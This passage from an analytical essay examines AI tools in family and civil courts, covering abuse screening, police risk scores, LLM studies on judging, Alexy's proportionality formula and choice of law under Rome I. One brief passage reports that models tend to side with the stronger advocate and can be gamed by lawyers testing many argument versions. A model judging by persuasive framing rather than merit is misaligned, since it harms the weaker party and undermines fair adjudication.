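Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues repeated the comparison with professional staff and 741 parents in Washington, D.C. (*Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation*, 2015). Of the parents who heard a list of specific acts, 55 per cent reported violence, against 39 per cent of those asked whether there had been "violence in your relationship". Reports of fear were also more common with the list, at 40 per cent against 17 per cent, though that longer screen had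 more questions about fear.

Better detection didn't change the overall share of couples whom staff sent to mediation in the same room. The specific questions identified 62 of 117 cases as high risk, and staff kept 25 of those out of joint sessions. The general questions identified 34 high-risk cases, and staff kept out 15. The specific questions therefore protected more people, but with either set of questions, staff still recommended joint mediation in more than half of the high-risk cases.

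Court may not be the best place for every high-risk couple. *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution*, a randomised trial among parents reporting high levels of violence, compared litigation with two forms of mediation, one by video and one with the parents in separate rooms. Parents felt safer in mediation, and litigation took three times as long. A screening tool that sends everyone it flags to court may therefore put some of them through a longer and more frightening process.

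### What police risk scores measure

Most British police forces have used the DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence) checklist since 2009. An officer asks the victim 27 questions, then rates her risk as standard, medium or high based on her answers, police records and professional judgement. DASH estimates the danger of future harm and can't establish whether someone coerced her into signing a particular document in the past.

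DASH has a poor record even at its own task. *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) analysed 41,570 cases between partners or former partners in one large city force and found that officers' ratings were little better than random. Researchers often score such tools by the chance that they rank a randomly chosen case that ended badly above one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The officers scored 0.54, according to *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment* (Caulfield, Gray and colleagues, 2025).

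Caulfield and colleagues found a better result, 0.67, for deadly violence in a Welsh force that had trained its officers and gave them background information during each call. Their comparison was easier than real police work, though, because it set offenders who went on to commit deadly violence against people with a single recorded incident and left out everyone in between. Officers had rated 16 of the 62 deadly offenders (26 per cent) as high risk at an earlier incident, against 5 per cent of the comparison group. A high rating is therefore some evidence of danger, but a lower rating does not show that an offender is safe. Lowering the threshold would identify more of the 62 but also flag many more of the others. Even at the current threshold, the 5 per cent rate would mean about 490 high ratings among the force's 9,201 one-time offenders.

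These figures may slightly understate DASH's accuracy, since police give more protection to women they rate as high risk. If the protection works, the rating looks like a false alarm. SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* also argues that the checklist supports professional judgement and doesn't replace it.

Software can do better than the officers did. *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022) describes a statistical model built from police records and census data. Caulfield and colleagues put its score at about 0.75 and report that adding the DASH answers made it no more accurate. This is good evidence for using records to predict repeat violence, but the model would be of little help to Ruth because she has never called the police. According to the NPCC's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools*, the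 College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, doesn't believe existing AI models can replace the first interview.

Spain relies more heavily on an algorithm. In its VioGén system, an officer enters answers to yes-or-no questions, and the system produces a risk level that helps determine how much protection the woman gets. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how VioGén rated Lobna Hemid low risk after 35 questions. The police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes another death.

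These two deaths can't give an error rate, because that would require the outcomes for everyone VioGén rated. The BBC reports that police in Malaga receive about ten reports a day and that VioGén places nine or ten women a month at "extreme" risk, roughly 3 per cent of reports. With so many women in the lower categories, some of them will be killed even if the ratings are good on average. A family court should therefore never treat a low score as evidence that a woman had nothing to fear.

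### Language models on stories of abuse

Language models can recognise abuse when someone describes it clearly. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers from people with experience of partner violence, suicidality or substance misuse into short case descriptions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old models, identified the type of risk with high accuracy, though they had more difficulty with suicidality than with partner violence. But the 50 people in the partner-violence group already knew that they had experienced it and had answered structured questions about it, whereas in a settlement file nobody has identified the abuse or asked the parties about it in this way.

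Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, used more ambiguous material, 475 Reddit posts by people asking for relationship advice. They made four versions of each post by changing the sexes of the two people and asked four models whether each version described partner violence. GPT and Grok flagged 12 to 20 per cent, and Gemini and Llama flagged 30 to 40 per cent. GPT flagged 16 per cent of posts with a female victim and a male perpetrator, but 12 per cent of the same posts with the sexes reversed.

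Nobody had established which posts really described abuse, so the study can't show which model was most accurate. Gemini's figures for all-female and all-male couples also need checking, because they are identical on all ten questions. Still, a court that chose Llama over GPT would get about twice as many warnings from the same stories. Women in Ballard's trial reported fear far more often than men. That statistic is relevant to whether the difference between the sexes can be defended, but a male victim is entitled to have the court assess what happened to him.

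The test by Chang and colleagues is closest to Ruth's situation, because the woman in it presents her surrender as her own wish. They sent the request for an apology letter to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five refused outright 70 per cent of the time in English but only 20 per cent in Chinese. In Hindi, these five called the tracking a form of control in 53 per cent of replies when the boyfriend's only stated reason was love, and in 40 per cent when the woman added that an ex had cheated on him.

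These results show that current models can recognise control even when it is polite and affectionate, but a court can't assume that they protect people equally well in different languages. The results don't show how often the models raise false alarms, because every version of the request involved coercion. A program that refused to write any apology would have had a perfect refusal rate.

### Finding patterns without exposing the victim

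In Ruth's case, software could look at the order of events as well as the tone of the messages. With access to her phone, it might find that she disagreed with Colin 40 times in two years and gave in within an hour on 38 of them, usually after he called. It might also find that her daily messages to her sister stopped one spring. A person reading 4,000 messages about shopping would probably miss these patterns, because no single message is alarming. *Artificial intelligence in intimate partner violence risk pathways*, a 2026 review, describes studies that use text mining to find coercive-control behaviours in police and legal texts. It distinguishes tools that retrieve hidden information from those that predict risk. Retrieval suits a court better, since the judge can read the 38 exchanges and Colin can offer another explanation.

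*Detecting Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence Using Qualitative Analyses and Machine Learning* points out that coercive control and psychological violence often occur together. A program trained on such cases may learn to detect insults rather than control, and then clear a controlling partner whose messages contain no insults.

Some people also tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a person. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked to an animated interviewer about their health. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of disclosing things than those who believed a person was. But unlike Ruth, they didn't face the risk that a former partner's lawyer would see their answers. A fair hearing usually requires the court to show Colin any allegation it relies on, and Ruth may not realise this while typing to a friendly chatbot. If Colin can read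 her phone, he may see her answers before the court does. Ballard and colleagues interviewed parents in separate rooms and didn't ask them about their own violence, because a court might have ordered the release of their answers. A screening tool needs at least the same care, and Ruth should know who will see her answers before she gives any.

False alarms are also a serious problem. In the Washington trial, 85 per cent of the parents who heard the specific questions reported some form of coercive control. If a court treated any such answer as proof, it would have to reopen almost every settlement, including many that both parents wanted and that gave their children a stable routine. A software warning can justify a private interview, but the tribunal still has to find the elements of duress or undue influence.

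People can also make accusations for tactical reasons. Ruth could ask a chatbot what coercive control looks like and fit her account to the answer. Colin could accuse her first, leave the worst messages out of the file, or write "take all the time you need" because he expects a judge to read it. A system that scores the text can give a higher score to whoever prepared better. An interviewer can ask Ruth for details that others can confirm, such as which neighbour heard the shouting, and ask Colin for the complete messages from his phone.

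## Weighing proportionality

Suppose the judge believes Ruth and finds that Colin controlled her. Since the divorce he has followed her home from work twice, and she asks for an order that bans him from her town for a year and makes him wear a GPS tag. Under the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, an English court can make an order like this only if it is necessary and proportionate. The judge has to decide whether such a wide ban is more severe than protecting Ruth justifies.

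Courts in Germany, Canada, Britain and many other countries use a four-step test for this kind of question. A measure that fails any step is disproportionate.

| Step | What the judge asks about Colin's order | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Does the law allow a court to restrict someone for this purpose? | Law. Protecting Ruth clearly qualifies. |
| Suitability | Would the ban and the tag make her safer? | Mainly facts and predictions |
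| Necessity | Would a milder order protect her as well? | Mainly predictions, with a value judgment inside |
| Balancing | Is the extra safety worth what the order costs Colin and the children? | Mainly values |

Software is most useful for assessing suitability and necessity. With good records of earlier orders, it could estimate how often people breach a ban from a whole town compared with a ban from one street. American criminal courts already use similar tools to predict whether a defendant will miss his trial or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six of these tools, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Someone still has to decide how high a risk must be before the court acts on it, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call a normative choice. If a tool puts the chance that Colin will turn up at Ruth's door at 20 per cent, more data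 cannot settle whether that risk justifies banning him from a town.

The necessity step involves a value judgment that is easy to miss, because a milder order rarely protects someone exactly as well as a harsher one. Suppose a ban from Ruth's street and the children's school would prevent nine-tenths of the visits that a ban from the town would prevent. A strict judge would find the town ban necessary because the milder order protects her less, while a more relaxed judge would accept nine-tenths as close enough. Anyone who writes a program to compare the two orders has to pick one of these readings.

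Other areas of law use looser versions of the test. English judges must keep a prison sentence to the shortest term that fits the seriousness of the offence. The US Constitution forbids only grossly disproportionate sentences, and in 2003 the Supreme Court let California imprison a man for 25 years to life for stealing three golf clubs, because he had earlier convictions. Courts choosing a remedy may compare its cost with its benefit. In 1995 the House of Lords refused to make a builder pay £21,560 to rebuild a swimming pool that was several inches too shallow, and the owner got £2,500 instead. Courts also compare a winner's legal costs with the sum in dispute, so a café that spent €40,000 on lawyers over a €9,000 coffee roaster would probably not recover the full €40,000.

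Under the four-step test, Colin's order has to be proportionate to a future danger, whereas a sentence has to be proportionate to what the offender has already done. A tool that predicts reoffending estimates future danger, so it is nearly useless for working out how much punishment a past theft deserves. If the tool rates a shoplifter as almost certain to steal again, ten years in prison would be a suitable way to stop him, but it would still be far too long a punishment for the theft.

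### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, wanted to show that judges can do the last step rationally, so that balancing is more than a report of their preferences. He wrote it as a formula:

W = (I1 × A1 × R1) / (I2 × A2 × R2)

The top line covers Colin's freedom, the principle that the order restricts, and the bottom line covers Ruth's safety, the principle that it serves. I is the severity of the interference with each principle. For Ruth's safety, this means how badly it would suffer if the judge refused the order. A is the abstract weight of the principle, or its importance before anyone looks at the facts. R is the reliability of the assumptions behind the claim. Alexy scores severity and abstract weight as 1, 2 or 4, and reliability as 1 (reliable), 1/2 (plausible) or 1/4 (not evidently false). If W is above 1, the interference with Colin's freedom outweighs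 the gain in safety and the order is disproportionate.

Colin says the ban will cost him his job because his employer's only workshop is in Ruth's town. The judge considers this serious (I1 = 4) and gives his freedom a middling abstract weight (A1 = 2). She has only his word for it, so the assumption is merely plausible (R1 = 1/2). She can ban him from Ruth's street in any case, so refusing the wider ban would affect Ruth's safety only moderately (I2 = 2). She gives safety the same abstract weight as freedom (A2 = 2), and camera footage shows that he followed Ruth (R2 = 1). W is therefore (4 × 2 × 1/2) / (2 × 2 × 1) = 1, a tie. If the employer confirms Colin's story in a letter, R1 rises to 1 and W to 2, and the judge should refuse the ban.

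The arithmetic is easy to do by hand, so Ruth's lawyer will dispute the inputs instead. If safety deserves an abstract weight of 4, W falls from 2 back to 1. W also falls to 1 if mechanics find work easily, which would make losing the job only a moderate interference.

Each score doubles from one step to the next, so moving any input by a single step doubles or halves W. Six inputs with three scores each give 729 combinations, and 393 of them (54 per cent) produce a tie or a result one step from a tie. Real disputes are probably close even more often, because people tend to settle the obvious ones. A model that sometimes gives an interference a 4 and sometimes a 2 would therefore often change who wins.

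Alexy designed the formula for courts that review laws, where a tie means the legislature's choice stands. Ruth's judge has no such default and must pick a side. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said of such close calls in an April 2026 lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it", according to the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* This is a reason to care whether a person or a machine decides, even if both would decide equally well.

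### Comparing things without a common unit

The formula only works if freedom and safety can be measured on the same scale, and some critics say they can't. This is the incommensurability objection. In 1988, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for incommensurability. If two options are exactly equal, a small improvement to one of them should make it better than the other. Suppose the judge finds the town ban neither better nor worse than refusing it, and Ruth then offers to shorten it by one day. If the options had been equal, that day would decide the case. Hardly anyone would think it does, so it seems the options weren't equal and had no common measure.

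Alexy replies that the judge compares how badly freedom and safety would each suffer, from the point of view of a legal order that protects both, and never has to compare the two directly. His standard example is the health warning on cigarette packets. The warning interferes only lightly with a tobacco company's freedom to do business, while smoking seriously endangers health, and people can see that the danger outweighs the interference without a unit for measuring either. He also holds that each rating needs reasons, so someone who rates an interference as "moderate" has to defend that rating, and others can refute it.

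This works well for cigarette packets, but less well when both sides stand to suffer seriously, because the judge then has to decide whose harm is worse, a comparison the critics doubt anyone can make. Alexy could fairly answer Raz's test by saying that a three-step scale is too coarse to register one day. But then a tie in his formula means only that the two sides are roughly level, and the formula doesn't help the judge choose between them.

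If the critics are right, a model that gives Colin's interference a 4 is making a choice that looks like a measurement, because there is no true value to measure. The same is true of a judge who gives it a 4, so the objection doesn't show that machines weigh values worse than people. But it does mean that the case for letting someone choose has to rest on their authority rather than their accuracy, and a judge has legal authority that a model lacks.

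On Alexy's view, a machine could in principle supply the scores, because a score is as good as the reasons for it, whoever wrote them. A score without reasons would be worthless. Afrouzi goes further in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* and argues that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's decision would lack the rationale that a valid decision needs, because it would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This argument is much stronger against machine-made decisions than against AI-assisted ones, because if a model drafts an argument that losing a job is a serious interference, the judge can examine it and adopt it as her own reason.

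Whoever picks the model also influences the scores. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five leading systems whether a company should break a contract when it gets a more profitable offer and can fully compensate the other side. On economically identical facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 per cent of the time. The models were advising, not deciding a case, so prompting them to act as judges might narrow the gap. Still, a court that chose one of them for its price could unknowingly acquire a strong view about keeping promises. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue that language models can't eliminate the need for human judgment in constitutional law. The contract results suggest that some of that judgment would move to the people who buy and configure the software.

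### What GPT-4o did with precedent and sympathy

The best-known experiment on AI judging reuses an earlier one on human judges. For *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. In a 2 × 2 design, they varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically. Each judge saw only one of the four versions of the case.

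The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. If this means percentage points, the gap is about seven votes among the roughly fifteen judges who saw each defendant, which is weak evidence for a claim about judges in general. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) describes a version with 299 judges from seven countries, and precedent made almost no difference there either.

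In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 federal judges. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character didn't. Law students had shown the same pattern in an earlier run of the experiment, while the judges had shown the opposite.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary written by Claude and lightly edited by them, describes these attempts. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

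They conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning a judge who follows the legal rules even when the outcome is bad, and that this makes it a worse judge. They consider human judges' ability to depart from a rule in such cases a strength, though it may look like a weakness. They also argue that a model that decides like a student must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

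The rival view is that GPT-4o did what judges are supposed to do. People plan their lives around precedents, and a defendant shouldn't go to prison because he seems unpleasant. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, discusses the experiment in Norton and Rapoport (2025), *I'll Be the Judge of That!*. She says that when the law compels a bad result, she will follow it reluctantly, though she may add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. Her approach lets a judge recognize that a rule is unjust without making its application depend on which judge hears the case.

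The argument from the students is weak because professionals may be better judges overall and still be worse at one task, such as ignoring whether a defendant is likeable. The judges' written reasons also count against the idea that they showed mercy on purpose. Spamann and Klöhn found that the reasons discussed precedent and policy but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics. A judge who departs from a rule because it would cause injustice should be willing to say so, if only so that an appeal court can disagree.

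The rival view also has a problem, because Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak. A model that is strongly affected by it may be giving it more weight than it deserves, which would also be a legal mistake.

Neither reading shows much about proportionality. The appeal depended on a point of law, and the defendant's character was irrelevant to it. In Colin's case, the law requires the judge to consider how the ban would affect him, so even a strict formalist would have to consider his job. To learn whether models can do that, researchers have to test them on questions where the law itself requires weighing.

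### Newer models, rules and standards

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since 2024. The two main follow-ups used somewhat newer models, but none of those is the latest in its line as of October 2026.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, described cases in which applying a legal rule conflicted with a just result. People took both the rule and justice into account, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide according to justice.

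This is more troubling for proportionality than *Judge AI* is, because balancing means giving some weight to each side. If a single instruction determines which side counts, the person who writes the instruction has done most of the weighing before the model receives the case. Asking for reasons barely changed the models' answers. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid. Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts, so the rigidity may depend partly on the model and the kind of case.

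Posner and his collaborators ran a second experiment, in which judges decided which American state's law governed a car accident. Some applied a fixed rule and others a more flexible standard. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, applied the law consistently and made no mistakes under either the rule or the standard.

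This is good evidence that newer models can reliably apply a legal test that has a clear answer. But the researchers counted every departure from the most straightforward reading of the law as an error. That makes sense for a rule. Under a standard, though, judges who departed from that reading may sometimes have been using the discretion it allowed them. A model that never uses discretion would get a perfect score in the experiment and could still be wrong about Colin, whose case has no straightforward reading.

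Judges may use their discretion less subtly than its defenders suppose. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites evidence that short decision rules can approximate the choices of many experts, possibly including judges. If a judge in practice grants every town ban where there is evidence of stalking and refuses the rest, replacing her with a model that applies the same rule would lose very little. It would also make the rule public, so Colin could challenge it.

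To score a model on balancing, researchers need a standard for good balancing. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a set of test cases, compares each answer with three references written by lawyers to place it between two kinds of failure, rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion. This is fairer than counting departures from a rule, but it also makes those lawyers' view of proportionality the standard that a developer will train the next model to meet.

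### Consistency and the average judge

Posner and Saran treat variety among judges as part of judges' strength, but it also means that similar cases get different sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average sentence than the individual judges' sentences were, which the study presents as a sign that the models may be more accurate.

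The consistency result is convincing, but the accuracy result is partly a product of the method. Suppose five judges give sentences of two, four, six, eight and ten years. The average is six years, and the judges' sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model whose output is always eight years differs from it by only two, so it would count as more accurate than the judges even though it adds two years to the average sentence. The judges' average is a good estimate of the right sentence if their errors are random, but if most of them are too harsh, a model that matches the average is too harsh in every case.

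An average also hides disagreement about values. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), on whether AI can predict what ordinary people find reasonable, cites legal scholarship that calls reasonableness partly statistical and partly prescriptive. Proportionality is similar. A survey can show that most judges would ban Colin from the town, but those judges could all be giving too little weight to his time with his children.

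*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows that a panel of models can miss a minority view. Three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, using the same official marking rules. The examiners split two to one over how to read those rules, and their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three leading models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 0.77 because they converged on the majority's reading. On the disputed answers, none of the 26 models reproduced the lone examiner's marks.

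Fifteen exam answers are a small sample, and marking exams is different from judging disputes. But the examiner who disagreed with the others wasn't necessarily wrong. Appeal courts publish dissents partly because later courts sometimes adopt them. If a court asked three models to score Colin's ban and they all gave the same answer, it would learn less than it would from three independent judges agreeing.

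### Same facts, different words

A model that treats like cases alike should give the same answer to the same case twice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this on 500 questions drawn from real disputes. Each question included the facts and competing arguments and asked who should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named a different winner when given exactly the same question again, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness in their replies.

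This is compatible with Katz and Zamir's finding that models vary much less than people, because a model can be less erratic than a group of people and still not be perfectly stable. The difficulty of the questions probably matters too. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose hard questions with real arguments on both sides, as proportionality disputes usually have. The three models they tested are now old, so a court can't use their results to judge how often a current model changes its answer.

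Averaging many runs would reduce this kind of instability, but not the model's sensitivity to wording. Two lawyers may describe the same order differently, one writing that it "banishes Colin from the town where he works" and the other that he "may go anywhere in England except one town". If a model reliably gives the first description a 4 for severity and the second a 2, averaging a thousand runs of each will not remove the difference, and W in Alexy's formula will be twice as high under the first description as under the second.

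*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this sort of sensitivity in legal interpretation, where the question is how an ordinary speaker would understand a text, and found that subtle changes to the prompt could alter a model's judgment. The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025) likewise describes models' experimental results in interpreting legal texts as brittle and arbitrary. Neither work concerns proportionality scores, but severity is at least as vague as the meaning of a word, so there is little reason to expect a model's answers to "how severe is this interference?" to be more stable.

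Supporters of AI interpretation reasonably argue that a model only has to beat the present system, which is slow, expensive and inconsistent. Purushothama and colleagues attribute this view to Hoffman and Arbel, who tested it on five contract scenarios with 20 machine-written paraphrases of each prompt. Five scenarios are far too few to settle the matter, but the method is a good one for courts. Before using a score for Colin's ban, a court could have software restate the facts in fifty neutral ways and show the judge how far the score moves. If it stays at 4, she has some reason to think the wording isn't driving it, but if it swings between 1 and 4, she should ignore it.

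That check works for accidental differences in wording, but lawyers choose their words to win. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports that models tend to side with the stronger advocate. If Colin's lawyer knows which model the court uses, he can test several hundred versions of his argument on it overnight and file the one that scores best, which he couldn't do with a human judge.

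## Choosing and establishing the governing law

The judge in the café case can't decide whether eleven weeks was a reasonable time for the repair until she knows which country's law defines "reasonable". That is a separate question from whether her court may hear the case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that AI has to distinguish the two questions, since one EU regulation determines which court has jurisdiction and another which law governs a contract. A court in Lyon may well have to decide a case under Belgian law.

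The European Union regulates governing law through *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), which lawyers call Rome I. A judge applying it classifies the dispute and looks for a connecting factor, a fact that ties the dispute to one country, such as the seller's location. If the contract names a law, she checks how far that choice counts. She then checks whether any rule overrides the governing law, and finally finds out what the governing law says. A short program could do some of these steps, but courts reading the same texts have disagreed on others.

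### From the contract to a country

The roaster contract is a sale of goods and does not specify a governing law, so Article 4 of Rome I applies the law of the country where the seller has its habitual residence. A company's habitual residence is the place of its central administration when it made the contract. A language model with the right facts can follow these rules mechanically.

Most EU countries have joined a UN convention on international sales. If both countries in the café case are members, the convention's rules apply to the sale unless the parties excluded them. In that case, a model that applied the seller's national sales law would be using the wrong rules, even though it had identified the right country.

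Classification gets harder when a contract does several things. Suppose the café owner had also agreed to sell the manufacturer's roasters to other cafés in her region. Under Article 4, a distribution contract is governed by the law of the distributor's country, here the café owner's, and a sale by the law of the seller's country, here the manufacturer's. If the contract is partly both, the judge has to identify its "centre of gravity" and apply the law of the country where the party performing that part is based. Software could count the clauses on each side or add up the money, but Rome I doesn't prescribe either measure. Article 4 also has an escape clause for contracts that are "manifestly more closely connected" with another country. A model can list the connections, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about when a closer connection is manifest, and the drafters wanted courts to keep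 some discretion.

Sometimes it isn't clear which regulation applies. *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026) discusses claims for damages under EU data protection law. If such a claim resembles a tort (a civil wrong outside contract), it may fall under the Rome II Regulation, which usually leads to the law of the claimant's home country. But Rome II excludes violations of privacy, so the court must also decide whether misusing someone's data is one. A model can set out the competing views, but if the judge asks it only for the governing law, it will probably pick one view, and she may never learn that there are others.

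### When the contract names a law

Under Article 3, the parties can choose the law for all or part of their contract. A program can easily find the sentence "This contract is governed by Bulgarian law". It takes more judgment to decide whether the parties chose a law without stating it, for instance by giving one country's courts exclusive jurisdiction.

Some protections apply whichever law the parties choose. If everything else about the deal is in one country, the parties can't avoid that country's mandatory rules, meaning those it doesn't let people contract out of. Article 6 gives consumers similar protection. If the café owner had bought the roaster for her own kitchen from a manufacturer that aimed its business at her country, a clause choosing the manufacturer's law couldn't take away the mandatory consumer protection of her home law.

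Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, argues that just as commercial parties may choose their governing law, they should be free to let a machine decide their dispute. The comparison is good, but it also supports limits. Rome I doesn't let consumers sign away their protection through a choice of law, which is a reason to be careful about letting them sign away a human decision.

Article 9 covers a much smaller group of rules, called overriding mandatory provisions, which apply whatever law governs the contract. A country regards these rules as crucial for safeguarding its public interests, such as its economic organisation. The judge can always apply those of her own country. She can give effect to those of the country of performance only if they make the performance unlawful, and even then she has to weigh the consequences. Article 21 lets her refuse to apply a foreign rule that is manifestly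 incompatible with her country's public policy.

### A Bulgarian clause and a Belgian agent

In *United Antwerp Maritime Agencies (Unamar) NV v Navigation Maritime Bulgare* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a dispute between Unamar, a Belgian company, and the Bulgarian container line for which it acted as agent. Their 2005 contract chose Bulgarian law and arbitration in Sofia. In December 2008 the Bulgarian company announced that it was ending the relationship for financial reasons, and Unamar sued in Antwerp for €849,557. It relied on a Belgian statute that provides compensation for agents when a contract ends and applies Belgian law to any agent whose main place of business is in Belgium. Both countries had implemented the same EU directive on agents' rights, but Belgium had gone beyond the minimum the directive required.

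The Antwerp commercial court held in 2009 that the statute displaced the parties' choice. The court of appeal disagreed in 2010, partly because Bulgarian law already gave Unamar the protection that the directive required. Belgium's Supreme Court then referred the question to the Court of Justice, which told national courts to interpret the exception strictly. If the chosen law already provides the directive's protection, they may override it only if a detailed assessment shows that their own legislature considered protection beyond the directive's crucial. The Court was applying the treaty that preceded Rome I, but said its reading also fitted Article 9.

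A model could identify an agency contract, find the clause, list every point on which the Belgian statute exceeds the directive and search the parliamentary debates. But no further fact about the contract would settle whether Belgium considered the additional compensation *crucial*. Max-EuP 2012's *Overriding Mandatory Provisions*, an encyclopedia entry, describes such rules as serving public goals rather than the balance between private parties. An agent's compensation looks like a private matter, which favours the Bulgarian clause, but the Court accepted that a country may take a particular interest in protecting agents.

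The human judges set a poor example. According to Lexgo's *Supreme Court rules that Belgian commercial agency law is mandatory*, the Belgian Supreme Court held in September 2014 that the statute passed the test, but it copied the Court of Justice's conclusion without explaining why. A language model would have given reasons, though they might not reflect how it reached its answer.

In principle, the Belgian rules displace only the Bulgarian rules on the same subject. Bulgarian law still governs other questions, such as how to interpret an unclear payment term, so a tool that replied "Belgian law applies" would be partly wrong.

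### Finding out what the foreign law says

Courts differ in how they establish foreign law. In England, the party who relies on it normally has to plead and prove it, often through an expert whom the other side can cross-examine. American courts also used to treat foreign law as a fact. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Foreign Law in State Courts*, federal judges now decide it as a question of law, and appeal courts consider it afresh. German judges have to research foreign law themselves.

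AI could make establishing foreign law much cheaper. In a dispute over a €9,000 roaster, a professor's report on a neighbouring country's contract law could cost a large part of the sum at stake. A model can translate the relevant code, look for decisions and check that the cases an expert cites exist.

Judges are least able to spot a mistake in a law they don't know. A judge will probably notice if an AI tool misstates her own country's sales law, but she may never have read a neighbouring country's. If she consults the tool privately, the parties can't challenge its answer either. The risk is greater in arbitration, where fabricated authorities have already appeared in a Québec award and courts seldom review awards for legal errors. Even an accurate translation of "reasonable time" won't reveal that the foreign courts usually allow only four weeks.

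A fluent answer may also describe the wrong country's law. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots' assumptions about the user's jurisdiction depend on the language of the question and can be wrong even when the rest of the answer is plausible. A question in French could come from France, Belgium, Switzerland or Senegal. A judge can avoid this problem by naming the country in the question.

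She also needs the right version of the law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether models can choose between the law before and after China's Civil Code, which took effect in 2021. The old law generally governs disputes that arose from events before then, but the date a contract was signed is not enough to determine which version applies. If the parties signed in 2019 and were still performing the contract in 2022, the Code governs a dispute about the 2022 performance.

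### How well models know other legal systems

Vos thinks Britain is lucky because American-built models are "relevant and comprehensive" for its lawyers. He says this isn't true for India, Africa and the Global South, and worries that countries there will lose control of their private law to the states where the models are built, chiefly the US and China. He gives no figures, but the concern is reasonable given how little training text comes from some countries.

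Evidence from 2026 partly supports this view. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China and on a parent's consent in Germany, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it. On multiple-choice questions that named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged at least 98 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, answered 96 per cent of the questions on Chinese law correctly but only 73 per cent of those on German law. Coverage is therefore unequal for some models, though the strongest have nearly closed the gap for these three legal systems. All three systems are large and well documented, so the result may not carry over to Bulgarian or Kenyan law.

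The models did worse when they had to match each country to its own conclusion. Claude got all three countries right in 87 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 in 44 per cent and Gemini in 41 per cent. A question entered the test only if three earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had agreed on the answer. Their successors are unlikely to have lost the ability to answer so many of these questions, so the format of the task may partly explain the low scores. The same filter probably inflates the high scores, since it removed questions on which the earlier models disagreed.

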